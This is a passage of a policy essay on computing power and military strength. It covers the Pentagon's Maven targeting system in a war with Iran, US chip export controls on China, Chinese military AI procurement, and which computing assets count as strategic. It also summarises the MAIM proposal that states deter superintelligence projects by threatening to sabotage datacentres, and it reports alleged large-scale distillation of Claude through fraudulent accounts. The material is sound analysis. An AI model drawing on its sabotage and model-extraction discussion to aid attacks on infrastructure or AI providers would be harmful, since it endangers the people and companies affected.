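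The compute-first view predicts a decisive advantage for the side with the best data infrastructure, but in this war an overwhelming advantage in computing had not produced a decisive result after nine months. It would be unfair to blame Maven for the whole outcome, because it was built to help find and strike targets, and no targeting system can decide what a war is for or what Iran's leaders will accept. The United States might also have done worse without it.

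### Faster targeting and faster adaptation

Adaptation changes the method that targeting applies to each new target. Suppose Iran replaced some of its launchers with decoys that Maven's vision models could not distinguish from real ones. Processing targets fifty times faster would then make American forces waste bombs on decoys faster. Their results would improve only after a full adaptation cycle, and no public source gives the length of such a cycle during the war.

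There is some evidence of real adaptation. Stanley told Congress that his teams had added new sources of signals intelligence and had met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. They also installed small computing nodes with units in the region. In September he said that operators rework the process themselves once they have the software. These changes depended on engineers who could reach the users and on permission to connect new data, and none obviously needed a large training run.

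In another example, the Pentagon moved Maven from Claude to other suppliers' models after rejecting Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Michael said in September that Maven's switch had finished months earlier, and that about 90 per cent of all the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved. He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both, though he was defending his own decision in a dispute still before the courts. The move shows that the military can replace a central piece of software within months during a war. This was possible because several American companies had already trained suitable models, which gives the compute-first view some indirect support.

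More computing could speed up adaptation directly through Ender's Foundry, a simulation environment that Stanley says will use data from live exercises to develop new tactics. His office also wants regional computing centres where engineers can fine-tune models to recognise local equipment and dialects. The Pentagon has not published results showing how much time either saves.

Stanley's criticisms of the Pentagon are mostly about supply. At the September conference, he said it was very good at tactical uses of AI but had not connected its logistics and procurement data well enough to prepare for fights of 90, 120 or 180 days. He doubted that its supply chains could sustain the strike rate of the first 38 days for months or years.

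## Whether withholding chips slows a rival's military

The denial claim is that a country can slow a rival's military by denying it computing power. The United States has tried to do this to China since October 2022. It has tightened, loosened and again tightened its rules, and some Chinese military buyers have obtained American chips throughout.

### The rules in December 2026

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, updated controls first released on 7 October 2022. The original controls restricted advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment. The update extended the restrictions to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the original limits.

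In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the export of some model weights. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on Nvidia's H200, a more capable version of the H100, and its equivalents. Officials would now consider each application to sell these chips to China separately, instead of presuming that they would refuse it. The change did not cover Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

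China then restricted the H200 itself. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, writes that Chinese companies' American licences reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips each, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, puts Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. In November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them.

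Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that limits this and took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any datacentre worldwide that they know will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Existing datacentres have 90 days to get a licence or stop. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. It formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

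"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s in one datacentre or a linked group. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but only about four seconds to do the arithmetic for retraining the small image detector. This fits the rule's stated aim of undermining such companies' ability to train advanced models, as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

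Congress may go further. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three export-control bills. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed the package.

On 16 October, China also proposed restricting exports of 23 of its own AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites and apps. It also exempts technology that developers have already published, so it would do little to stop another country's forces from fine-tuning Chinese open-weight models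 that are already available.

### The case for controls

Supporters of chip controls first point out that frontier training needs tens of thousands of closely linked chips. In the War on the Rocks article *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) estimates that the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing and China 15 per cent. Elbaum thinks Chinese laboratories lack the computing capacity for the trial and error needed to discover frontier abilities from scratch, and that renting chips overseas only partly makes up the shortfall.

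Chips are also the input that China finds hardest to replace. In an article for the Modern War Institute, the US Army researcher Kyle Dotterrer notes that China has more than twice America's electricity generating capacity and is adding capacity fifteen times as fast. Chinese developers are more likely to run short of chips than of power, whereas American developers may have chips they cannot power. But cheap, plentiful power reduces the effect of controls, because it lets Chinese companies use domestic chips that do less work per watt.

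Supporters want chip controls to cover the whole country because its civilian and military developers use the same chips. A server bought to run a chatbot can also train a targeting model, and officials may not know who the buyer really is. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) relays a New York Times finding that the Commerce Department cleared the assembly of H200 servers by New Matrix, a Beijing firm with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted company.

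*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, 2019) argues more broadly that copying the leading country's weapons has become much harder as weapons have become more complex. Many scholars had assumed that a country that starts late could save time and money this way. A military aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and around 300,000 in the 2010s, and a small mismatch between any of them can ruin the design. Much of the knowledge needed to avoid such mismatches is in the habits of engineering teams, so spies cannot photograph it. The paper compares Germany before the First World War, which matched Britain's new Dreadnought battleships within a few years, with China, which struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite extensive cyber espionage.

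The theory fits advanced chipmaking very well. Factories depend on machines that few companies can build and on staff who have spent years learning to run them, so restrictions on chipmaking equipment may last longer than restrictions on chips. The theory fits trained models badly, because a copied file of weights works as well for a thief as for its owner. A weapon that contains a model lies in between. Connecting the model to sensors, radios and commanders is the kind of work that Gilli and Gilli argue is hard to imitate, but withholding datacentre chips does little to make it harder.

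### How long a shortage could last

A country with fewer chips can eventually reach the leader's present level because better methods reduce the computing needed. Suppose the leader has *r* times as much computing and the amount needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year. The follower catches up with where the leader is today after

*t* = ln *r* / ln *g* years.

Elbaum's shares imply that *r* is about 5. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for *g* was 6, and Dotterrer uses about 3.

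| Leader's advantage in computing | Delay if needs fall sixfold a year | Delay if needs fall threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 11 months | 18 months |
| 20 times | 20 months | 33 months |

Each fourfold worsening of the chip shortage adds nine to fifteen months to the follower's delay. The formula assumes that both countries put an equal share of their chips into their largest training run and that the follower learns the better methods.

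Observed gaps are shorter. Dotterrer puts open-weight models about three months behind the best closed ones, and the AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in cyber skills. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so on these measures Chinese developers are doing better than a five-to-one disadvantage would predict. They may be concentrating their chips on fewer runs, using chips not counted in the official shares, or learning from American models.

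Even the observed gap between Chinese and American companies may not show how much the controls have achieved, because that depends on how Chinese companies would have done in a free market. If they would have been level with American ones, the controls account for the whole gap. If they would have been behind anyway, the controls account for less than that. If China's engineers and electricity would have put them ahead, the controls have had an effect larger than the gap.

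### How chips and abilities get through

In May 2025 Jensen Huang of Nvidia said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed computers containing them were being smuggled, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). The research company SemiAnalysis counts more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be 1 million to 1.5 million chips, if each uses 1 to 1.5 kilowatts depending on whether cooling and other equipment are included.

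By comparison, China's 15 per cent of the world's GPUs is about a million, if the five million American GPUs that Pruet and colleagues counted are three-quarters of the total. Smuggled chips could therefore make up much of China's stock or, if the 15 per cent excludes them, roughly double it. Both figures are too rough to tell which.

An army is easier to supply with chips than a frontier laboratory because it needs fewer of them. A hundred chips fit in thirteen eight-chip servers. By the earlier estimate, the Pentagon's heaviest reported day of language-model use during the war with Iran would have needed roughly 12,000 chips, about 1 per cent of a national stock of a million. A government that gives its armed forces priority can find that many even when its companies are short of chips. Russia's experience under sanctions also suggests that the small chips carried on drones are harder to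 withhold than datacentre hardware.

Domestic chips fill another part of the gap. According to James, they had already taken over the Chinese market by the time the first H200s arrived. Beijing may have refused to admit 600,000 American chips because it expects domestic supply to be adequate, or because it will accept slower progress now to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off. In either case, China's own government has imposed much of the recent restriction on the country's computing.

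#### Distillation

Distillation, which trains a cheaper "student" model on a stronger model's answers, can pass on an ability without any chip crossing a border. The stronger model runs on its American owner's hardware, and only its answers reach the student. Elbaum reports that Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of making millions of requests to its Claude models through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

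Suppose a laboratory collects ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each and trains a student model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. One training pass over the answers takes about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, which a hundred chips could complete in under two days. Blocking the accounts it uses to collect answers would hinder this laboratory far more than withholding another thousand chips.

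But the student must already be a capable model. Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford experiment that cost $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama model. The comparison makes distillation look cheaper than it is, because the Stanford team started with a trained Llama model and used answers from an OpenAI model to teach it to follow instructions. The $600 covered only the later stage of training. A country without the chips to train a good base model would still need to download one.

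Elbaum considers it highly likely that distillation explains a significant part of China's progress, but accepts that its share would be hard to measure. Elbaum argues mostly by elimination that Chinese laboratories lack chips, so something else must be helping them. Better algorithms and smuggled hardware could also be contributing. Distillation also involves a delay, because nobody can query a model until its owner releases it. Elbaum therefore wants the Pentagon to pay companies for a period of exclusive use of important new models before they go on sale.

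#### Ideas and published models

Dotterrer argues against relying on controls because ideas about AI now spread within weeks or months. Physicists everywhere have understood nuclear fission for decades, yet only nine countries have built a nuclear weapon, because governments can restrict enriched uranium. AI chips are much harder to withhold because they are commercial goods that companies make in growing numbers. DeepSeek combined techniques from Western research to make its R1 model, released in January 2025, despite a severe shortage of computing power. Other Chinese laboratories soon built on R1.

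Dotterrer concludes from this that the advantage goes to whoever fields a model fastest. His account also leaves a large role for computing, since he lists it among the things that determine who can act on a published idea. Open publication narrows the lead in models that chips give a country, but a country still needs chips to run the models it downloads.

### What the Chinese military buys

Chinese military units publish some of their purchase records. *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identified 97 individual AI chips in records from 2020. Nearly all were designed by American companies, chiefly Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi. The study found no public orders for Chinese-designed high-end AI chips.

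The buying continued after October 2022. Reuters found in *China's military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite US ban* (2024) that the Harbin Institute of Technology, a university with close ties to the defence industry, had bought six Nvidia A100 chips in May 2023 to train a deep-learning model. A military unit in Wuxi sought three A100s in October 2023 and one H100 in January 2024. These orders are tiny compared with a frontier cluster, but six A100s could retrain the small detector in about half an hour.

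The small orders might mean that the units needed only a few chips, that larger purchases take place under secret contracts, or that contractors buy the hardware and sell the army a finished product. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. About three-quarters of the organisations that won two or more were "nontraditional" suppliers, without the declared state ownership typical of the big defence groups. American officials can blacklist a state arms maker fairly easily, but they may not know that a small private firm supplies the military if it has only recently won its first contract.

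Records of AI models suggest that China's military relies heavily on models trained by others. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the Academy of Military Science, had built ChatBIT, a military question-answering model, by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 military dialogue records. If each record held 1,000 tokens, one pass through them would have taken a single H100 less than six hours. Meta had used at least 10,000 times as much computing to train the original model. More recently the military has turned to Chinese models. Reuters' *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025) found a dozen military tenders that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

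The switch makes the military more dependent on Chinese companies' computing capacity, and chip controls would most plausibly affect the military through this dependence. A shortage that delays DeepSeek's next model by six months also delays the army's use of that model by about as long, even if the army has all the chips it needs for fine-tuning.

Chinese military writers mostly name obstacles other than chips. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024, CSET) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI in war. The writers worried about collecting and managing military data, building good enough sensors and communications networks, testing AI systems, and trusting them in combat. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own, and more chips would not supply it. Most of the articles were published before the chip controls or soon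 after, so they cannot show whether a shortage of chips has since become a serious complaint.

### The supercomputer precedent

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of powerful computers to the Soviet bloc, and the United States kept licensing rules for them after the Soviet Union collapsed. By the mid-1990s, ordinary commercial servers were starting to exceed the performance limits in those rules. In *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the US government, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) asked whether controls could still be justified.

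They thought three things had to be true: there were important military problems that weaker computers could solve only badly or not at all, some country of concern had the scientists and armed forces to use the solutions, and the machines could be controlled in practice. A room-sized supercomputer was fairly controllable because it sold in small numbers for millions of dollars and needed its maker's engineers, but a server was not if it sold in thousands through dealers and its owner could upgrade it by adding processors.

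To judge military need, they looked for the least powerful machine that could usefully do a job. They did not rely on what an American laboratory owned, because laboratories generally use the biggest machine they can get. They then compared these requirements with a floor, which was the performance of the best machines that governments could no longer control. A licensing limit below the floor would burden exporters without denying anyone computing power. A limit was useful only if an important application needed more performance than the floor provided.

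The study measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). In mid-1995 the United States required licences above 1,500 Mtops, but Goodman and colleagues put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 and expected it to pass 16,000 by the end of the decade. Much established weapons design needed only performance below the floor. Some demanding work still needed more, so controls could remain useful for a few years, but further applications would fall below the floor as commercial machines improved. The government raised its limits that October and kept raising them, and by 2002 the limit for countries such as China and Russia was 190,000 Mtops.

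Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office, criticised the study in 1998. It said the study had too little evidence for the claim that the machines were uncontrollable, and no analysis of how countries of concern would use them militarily. The second gap remains in today's debate, where estimates of China's total computing capacity are much more common than estimates of how its armed forces use it.

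AI chips would do badly on the Stanford study's test of controllability because they are small, sell in millions and work in combination. But nearly all the advanced ones come from one manufacturer, which gives governments a point of control that the server market of 1995 lacked. Even under the November rule, a Chinese company can still rent the equivalent of about 760 H100s from one foreign datacentre before the special licence requirement applies.

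Withholding chips is likely to remain useful for longer where an army must match its opponent's latest AI. Recognising a particular tank takes no more computing next year than this year, so once a rival can get enough chips for the task despite the controls, they no longer hold it back. Breaking into a network may take more computing each year, because the defender may also be using a better model.

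### What controls could delay

Nobody has published a measurement of how long withholding chips has delayed a Chinese military system, so the ranges below are estimates. They combine the observed gaps between models, the catch-up formula and the earlier figures on computing needs.

| Military use | What it needs | Plausible delay from chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Updating target recognition on drones | One chip for training and a small one on each drone | None that would matter |
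| Fine-tuning a published language model | One or a few servers | None to a few days |
| Large simulations and design studies | Hundreds or thousands of chips | Weeks to months, if companies have first claim on the chips |
| Running language models for headquarters | Perhaps 12,000 chips at the Pentagon's reported peak | Little now, but more if demand grows a hundredfold |
| Cyber operations with the newest models | A frontier model, trained at home or copied | Three to 18 months |
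| Training a frontier model without foreign help | Tens of thousands of linked chips | One to three years |

The last range depends on controls also holding back Chinese chipmaking and on distillation becoming much harder. If either condition fails, the delay should be closer to the few months that now separate the models.

The value of a delay depends on how the United States uses it. Dotterrer reports that the Pentagon has told its staff to integrate commercial models within 30 days of release. A force that met this deadline could benefit from most of a seven-month lead, but slower fielding could erase the lead entirely.

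## What makes a chip or a datacentre a strategic asset

The case for withholding chips and the case for building datacentres quickly both rest on the idea that these are strategic assets. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) defines an asset as strategic if it needs attention from the highest levels of the state, because companies and individual military services would not look after the national interest in it by themselves. This is stricter than everyday use, in which "strategic" often means little more than "important".

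### Ding and Dafoe's test

Their test is a rough formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation.

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the people making the decision. Nationalisation here means how far the externality helps or harms one nation more than its rivals, not state ownership.

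Because the factors multiply, a score near zero on any one makes the total close to zero. Infantry need machine guns, but most countries can easily build or buy them, so heads of government can leave the matter to others. A new brewing method might give its inventor a lasting lead, but beer hardly affects national power. Companies underfund basic medical research because they can't capture all its benefits, but rival nations share those benefits too.

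Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of strategic asset. One is the cumulative asset, where an early lead is hard to overcome because newcomers face high costs and years of learning. Chinese makers of aircraft engines, for example, still lagged behind the leading producers when Ding and Dafoe wrote, despite government support.

Infrastructure assets benefit a whole economy or military, so no single investor has enough reason to pay for them. Railways benefited American industry in this way in the nineteenth century. Radar strengthened air defence, but only in countries whose services shared it. The German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s but did not tell the air force. Two days after Britain declared war in 1939, German radar detected a British bomber raid, but no fighters took off to intercept it. Britain started with less advanced radar but quickly built it into a working air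 defence system.

Dependency assets have few substitutes and a supply that an enemy could cut. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. During the war, the British naval blockade stopped the shipments to Germany.

An asset can belong to more than one kind. Oil belongs to all three, and so do computer chips.

In the 1980s American officials, worried about Japan, drew up long lists of critical technologies. Ding and Dafoe found that the lists mostly ranked technologies by usefulness and seldom considered whether the government needed to do anything about them. Washington treated the whole machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports, although some of the tools were standard products that many countries made. The limits also held back new European suppliers who were reducing American dependence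 on Japan. The defence establishment paid little attention to rayon until November 1988, when the only maker of the fibres used in its missiles and rockets announced that it was closing. These cases illustrate the test of whether government action is needed, but, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge, they don't prove that states using it do better.

Deptula's argument resembles those lists because he shows that datacentres are important but says little about externalities. He could reply that local opposition creates one. Residents near a datacentre put up with the noise and the electricity prices, while the whole country gets the military benefit, so local decisions could leave the country with too few datacentres. That argument is sound if the country is short of them.

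### Chip factories, chips, datacentres and electricity

Ding and Dafoe discuss chips and electricity but not datacentres. The ratings below extend their test to the present. They apply to a large power such as the United States unless the table specifies another kind of country.

| Asset | Cumulative | Infrastructure | Dependency | Strategic level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | High | High | High | Very high |
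| AI chips | High | High | High, but slow to take effect | High |
| Training datacentres | Moderate | Moderate, since rivals can copy published models | Low with a secure supply of chips | Moderate, unless a lead in models proves decisive |
| Inference datacentres | Low | Moderate | Low with many sites, high with few | Low in a large country, high in a small one at war |
| Electricity supply | Low | High | High if an enemy can attack the grid | High |

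Chip factories are the clearest example of a strategic asset. *Global Supply Chains and Critical Infrastructure* (Wilse-Samson) lists four conditions for a chokepoint: concentrated supply, difficult substitution, industries that depend on the product, and years of work to build an alternative. Advanced chips, nearly all of which come from TSMC, meet all four. The price a company pays TSMC doesn't include the risk to its country if a war over Taiwan stops production. How serious that risk is for the country depends on whether it would lose more than its rival. If a war cut off both China and the United States from TSMC's chips, the country with more factories of its own would have the advantage, even if its chips were worse.

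The strategic importance of AI chips comes mostly from the factories that make them. But a chip works for years after purchase, so a country can stockpile chips and rely on them for a time.

Training datacentres are expensive enough to keep most newcomers out, and their operators learn from experience. But companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing, so it is hard to argue that they invest too little in it. If a datacentre produces an open-weight model, rivals get much of the benefit, as they do with basic science. Companies are more likely to underinvest in protecting datacentres, because the owner of a bombed datacentre loses a building and some customers, while the country may lose its payment system.

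That concern also applies to datacentres used for inference, but one can more easily take over another's work. An American agency that lost one could move its work to another. A country with only a few sites, all within reach of the same missiles, might have to depend on foreign datacentres.

Ding and Dafoe date electricity's period of great strategic importance to 1890–1920, when it was transforming industry. AI may have begun another such period. New power plants and transmission lines take years to build, serve hospitals and arms factories as well as datacentres, and mostly benefit the country they are in. Unlike chips, electricity is very hard to store in large quantities.

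A government can't choose a policy from a high score alone, because policies that suit one kind of strategic asset can damage another. Before the First World War, Churchill had to decide whether the British navy should switch from coal to oil. Oil made ships faster and extended their range, but Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import oil from distant countries. Export controls on chipmaking equipment involve a similar trade-off. When Ding and Dafoe wrote, American firms had about half the world market. Withholding the equipment from China exploits its dependence, but also hands sales to European and Japanese competitors in an industry where sales help a leader stay ahead.

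### Olson's objection

The economist Mancur Olson thought governments greatly exaggerated how many goods were indispensable. In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), he asked how Britain, which depended heavily on imported food, had avoided famine in the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars. A VoxEU column on his work gives figures for the Second World War. Before the war, Britain imported more than three-quarters of its wheat and flour, fats, butter, cheese and sugar. By 1942 food imports had fallen to half the rate of the war's first months, and home production replaced only part of the loss. Yet calorie consumption per person stayed essentially constant throughout the war.

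Olson attributed this to substitution. A rich country uses every good for many purposes, some of which matter little. When supplies fall, people give up the least valuable uses and find replacements for others. He concluded that it is "the type of use that distinguishes a necessity from a luxury", not the type of good. On this view, some uses of chips are indispensable but most are not, so it is a mistake to ask whether chips in general are indispensable.

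His argument implies that if essential uses take a share *e* of the normal supply, a cut smaller than 1 − *e* need not affect them, provided the government can redirect what is left. The Pentagon's heaviest reported day of language-model use would have needed only about 1 per cent of a national stock of a million AI chips, so a country with that many could lose almost 99 per cent of its computing before it had to reduce this use. But a ministry may be unable to move secret work to commercial datacentres, even if those have capacity left.

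Olson accepted that substitution has limits. It works best in a wealthy economy that has lost only part of its supply, and a shortage can do a lot of harm before it succeeds. In April 2025 China began requiring licences for exports of rare earths, metals used in motors and electronics. According to the IMF (2026), the resulting shortage threatened to close car, defence and electronics production lines in the United States and elsewhere. The Economist's *Xi Jinping’s weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* adds that after the supply resumed, the American president lifted controls on some Nvidia chips. The article expects the restrictions to fail in the long term, as Olson would have predicted, but China had already gained access to those chips.

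Silicon Continent's *Trading with Bullies* describes a more recent attempt to measure how hard substitution would be, a 2025 analysis by Kooi. In this analysis, no sector is strategic in itself, and the government should subsidise a sector in proportion to how much the price of its capital goods, such as machinery, would rise in the specific war the government is preparing for. A crisis over Taiwan would make chip production capacity far more expensive, because many industries need chips and few can replace them, but it would not do the same for corn. This is consistent with Olson's point that what counts as strategic depends on circumstances, but it allows that some goods deserve special treatment.

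### Ball bearings and oil

The Allied bombing of Germany included two famous attempts to cripple the economy, each aimed at a single product, of which one failed and one succeeded. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) studied both, using factory records and interviews with German officials.

Ball bearings seemed an ideal target because nearly every machine with moving parts used them and about half of Germany's output came from plants near Schweinfurt. On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked, and September production there was 35 per cent of its earlier level. A second raid in October again did severe damage. But the Americans lost 36 bombers in the first raid and 62 in the second, and did not return for four months. Germany used the time to disperse the industry, redesign equipment to use other kinds of bearing, and draw on its stocks. The machine tools had survived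 much better than the buildings. By autumn 1944 production was back to its level before the raids, and the survey found no evidence of a measurable effect on essential war production.

The campaign against oil began in May 1944. Germany made all its aviation fuel in a few synthetic plants, which turned coal into liquid fuel. Their output fell from an average of 316,000 tons a month before the attacks to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Up to 350,000 people worked on repairs, rebuilding and dispersal, but the plants were too large and complex to disperse easily.

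The repair crews often worked very quickly. Leuna, the largest plant, went out of production on 12 May and was partly running again about ten days later. The Allies attacked it 22 times, often just as output was recovering, and held its average production to 9 per cent of capacity.

Germany used up its fuel stocks within about six months. It cut pilot training, and in early 1945 Soviet forces overran 1,200 German tanks that had no petrol. The synthetic plants also supplied nitrogen, which had replaced the Chilean nitrates of the previous war. Farming had used 54 per cent of Germany's nitrogen, so at first the government protected explosives by giving farmers less, as Olson's theory predicts. But monthly nitrogen output fell from 75,000 tons to about 20,000 by the end of 1944. Even if farmers had received none, the other uses would have had little more than half their earlier supply. The army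 ended up filling shells with a mixture of explosive and rock salt.

The oil campaign was also much heavier, so the comparison isn't a clean test of substitution. The Allies dropped about 12,000 tons of bombs on the ball-bearing industry and 18,328 tons on Leuna alone. They had also largely defeated the German air force by the time of the oil campaign, so they could attack repeatedly. Sustained attacks on Schweinfurt might have achieved more. The survey's evidence still suggests that a shortage becomes crippling when the enemy uses up its stocks quickly, can't disperse production and has no time to recover between attacks.

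### Which case computing resembles

Over a few weeks, military computing mostly resembles ball bearings, in that stocks and substitutes can make up for lost supply. Trained models keep working if training stops, and engineers can move some work to other datacentres, use smaller models or postpone experiments. Chips can survive damage to the building around them, as Yandex said its supercomputers did. Ukraine's October strikes hit about 11 per cent of Russia's datacentre capacity. By Olson's rule, a cut of that size should hardly affect the military if it can take over other capacity.

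Electricity is more like oil. A datacentre uses it continuously, and one with no grid supply stops when its batteries and generator fuel run out. Inference, like fuel, is needed continuously, because staff cannot stockpile answers to questions they have not asked yet. An enemy trying to stop a country's computing within weeks would therefore probably do better to attack the power supply than the chips, at least where datacentres lack their own power plants.

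Repair times could make datacentres more vulnerable than the German plants were. Leuna's crews could usually restart production within days, so the bombers had to return repeatedly. If replacement servers take six months to arrive, as an industry source expected after the Yandex strikes, two successful attacks a year might keep a site closed. The owner would probably respond as the ball-bearing makers did, by moving surviving equipment to smaller, secret sites, which works for small clusters but not for frontier training.

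Over years, the supply of new chips becomes the main concern. Suppose two countries start with equal stocks. One loses all access to new chips and a tenth of its remaining chips fail each year, while the other doubles its stock annually. After three years, the first has 73 per cent of its original stock and the second has eight times its original stock, or about eleven times as much as the first. As with chip controls, the first country would fall far behind only in work where success depends on matching the other's computing.

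A long loss of chip factories would resemble the Allied bombing of Germany's oil industry in one way, because they are as hard to disperse as the synthetic fuel plant at Leuna was. But the effect would take years to build up, whereas Germany's fuel ran out in six months.

### Datacentres as targets for sabotage

A government has a reason to destroy a rival's datacentre if it believes the datacentre could soon produce decisive power. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, proposes a system of deterrence based on this motive. Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) summarises the argument and answers its critics.

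"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence might invent weapons that defeated its rivals' nuclear forces, and that no rival could safely trust a promise not to use them. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage any project that came close. Sabotage would be possible because frontier training needs datacentres that are too large and hot to put underground easily, and because most laboratories have lax security. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It recommends that states make their threats predictable by agreeing on red lines and a ladder of increasingly severe responses. It also recommends that they let rivals verify what they are building, and avoid hardening datacentres in ways that look like a drastic escalation.

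Some critics doubt the premise. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney note that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, which makes a decisive lead less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI systems doing research without human involvement could turn a small lead into a huge one before rivals caught up. Nobody knows whether that would happen, but Rendall and colleagues point out that fear of it, even if unjustified, could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

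Wildeford and Delaney also object, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that the threat has no clear trigger, whereas nuclear deterrence responds to an unmistakable event, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja name fully autonomous AI research as a red line and add that vague red lines can also work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while the automation of research is gradual. Google DeepMind reported that people still steered or contributed to about 88 per cent of code changes, but it is unclear how far that share would have to fall to cross the red line.

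A rival would also have to see the line being crossed. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is harder than the paper suggests. Satellite images can show a datacentre's cooling equipment, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, argues more generally that arms-control methods based on counting and capping weapons don't suit AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal, and that inspections and checks on the location of chips would improve visibility. They also think deterrence would give states a reason to accept such measures. If so, the threats would have to work for a while without the visibility that is supposed to make them safe.

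David Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion in *Refining MAIM*, an analysis for MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk. He finds that the current proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. One of his concerns is that autonomous research might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections are for months to years.

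Another objection concerns incentives. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, observe that a state that obeys the threat loses its AI programme, and one that ignores it loses no more than that. A small calculation supports them. Suppose success is worth *V*, the project costs *C*, and sabotage stops it with probability *s*. Continuing is worthwhile as long as

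(1 − *s*)*V* > *C*.

If a project's prize is worth ten times its cost, sabotage has to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time to deter it. Nuclear deterrence also depends on the damage from retaliation. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), greater damage raises the prize needed to justify a nuclear first strike, but a race for human-level AI has no comparable threat of retaliation.

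Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the proposal can be useful even if it doesn't stop every project. Increasingly severe interference would raise costs, push developers towards less dangerous methods and reveal which state was determined to continue. They reject comparisons with nuclear retaliation because MAIM is pre-emption, which they liken to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran five months after the essay appeared, so that precedent is not reassuring about escalation.

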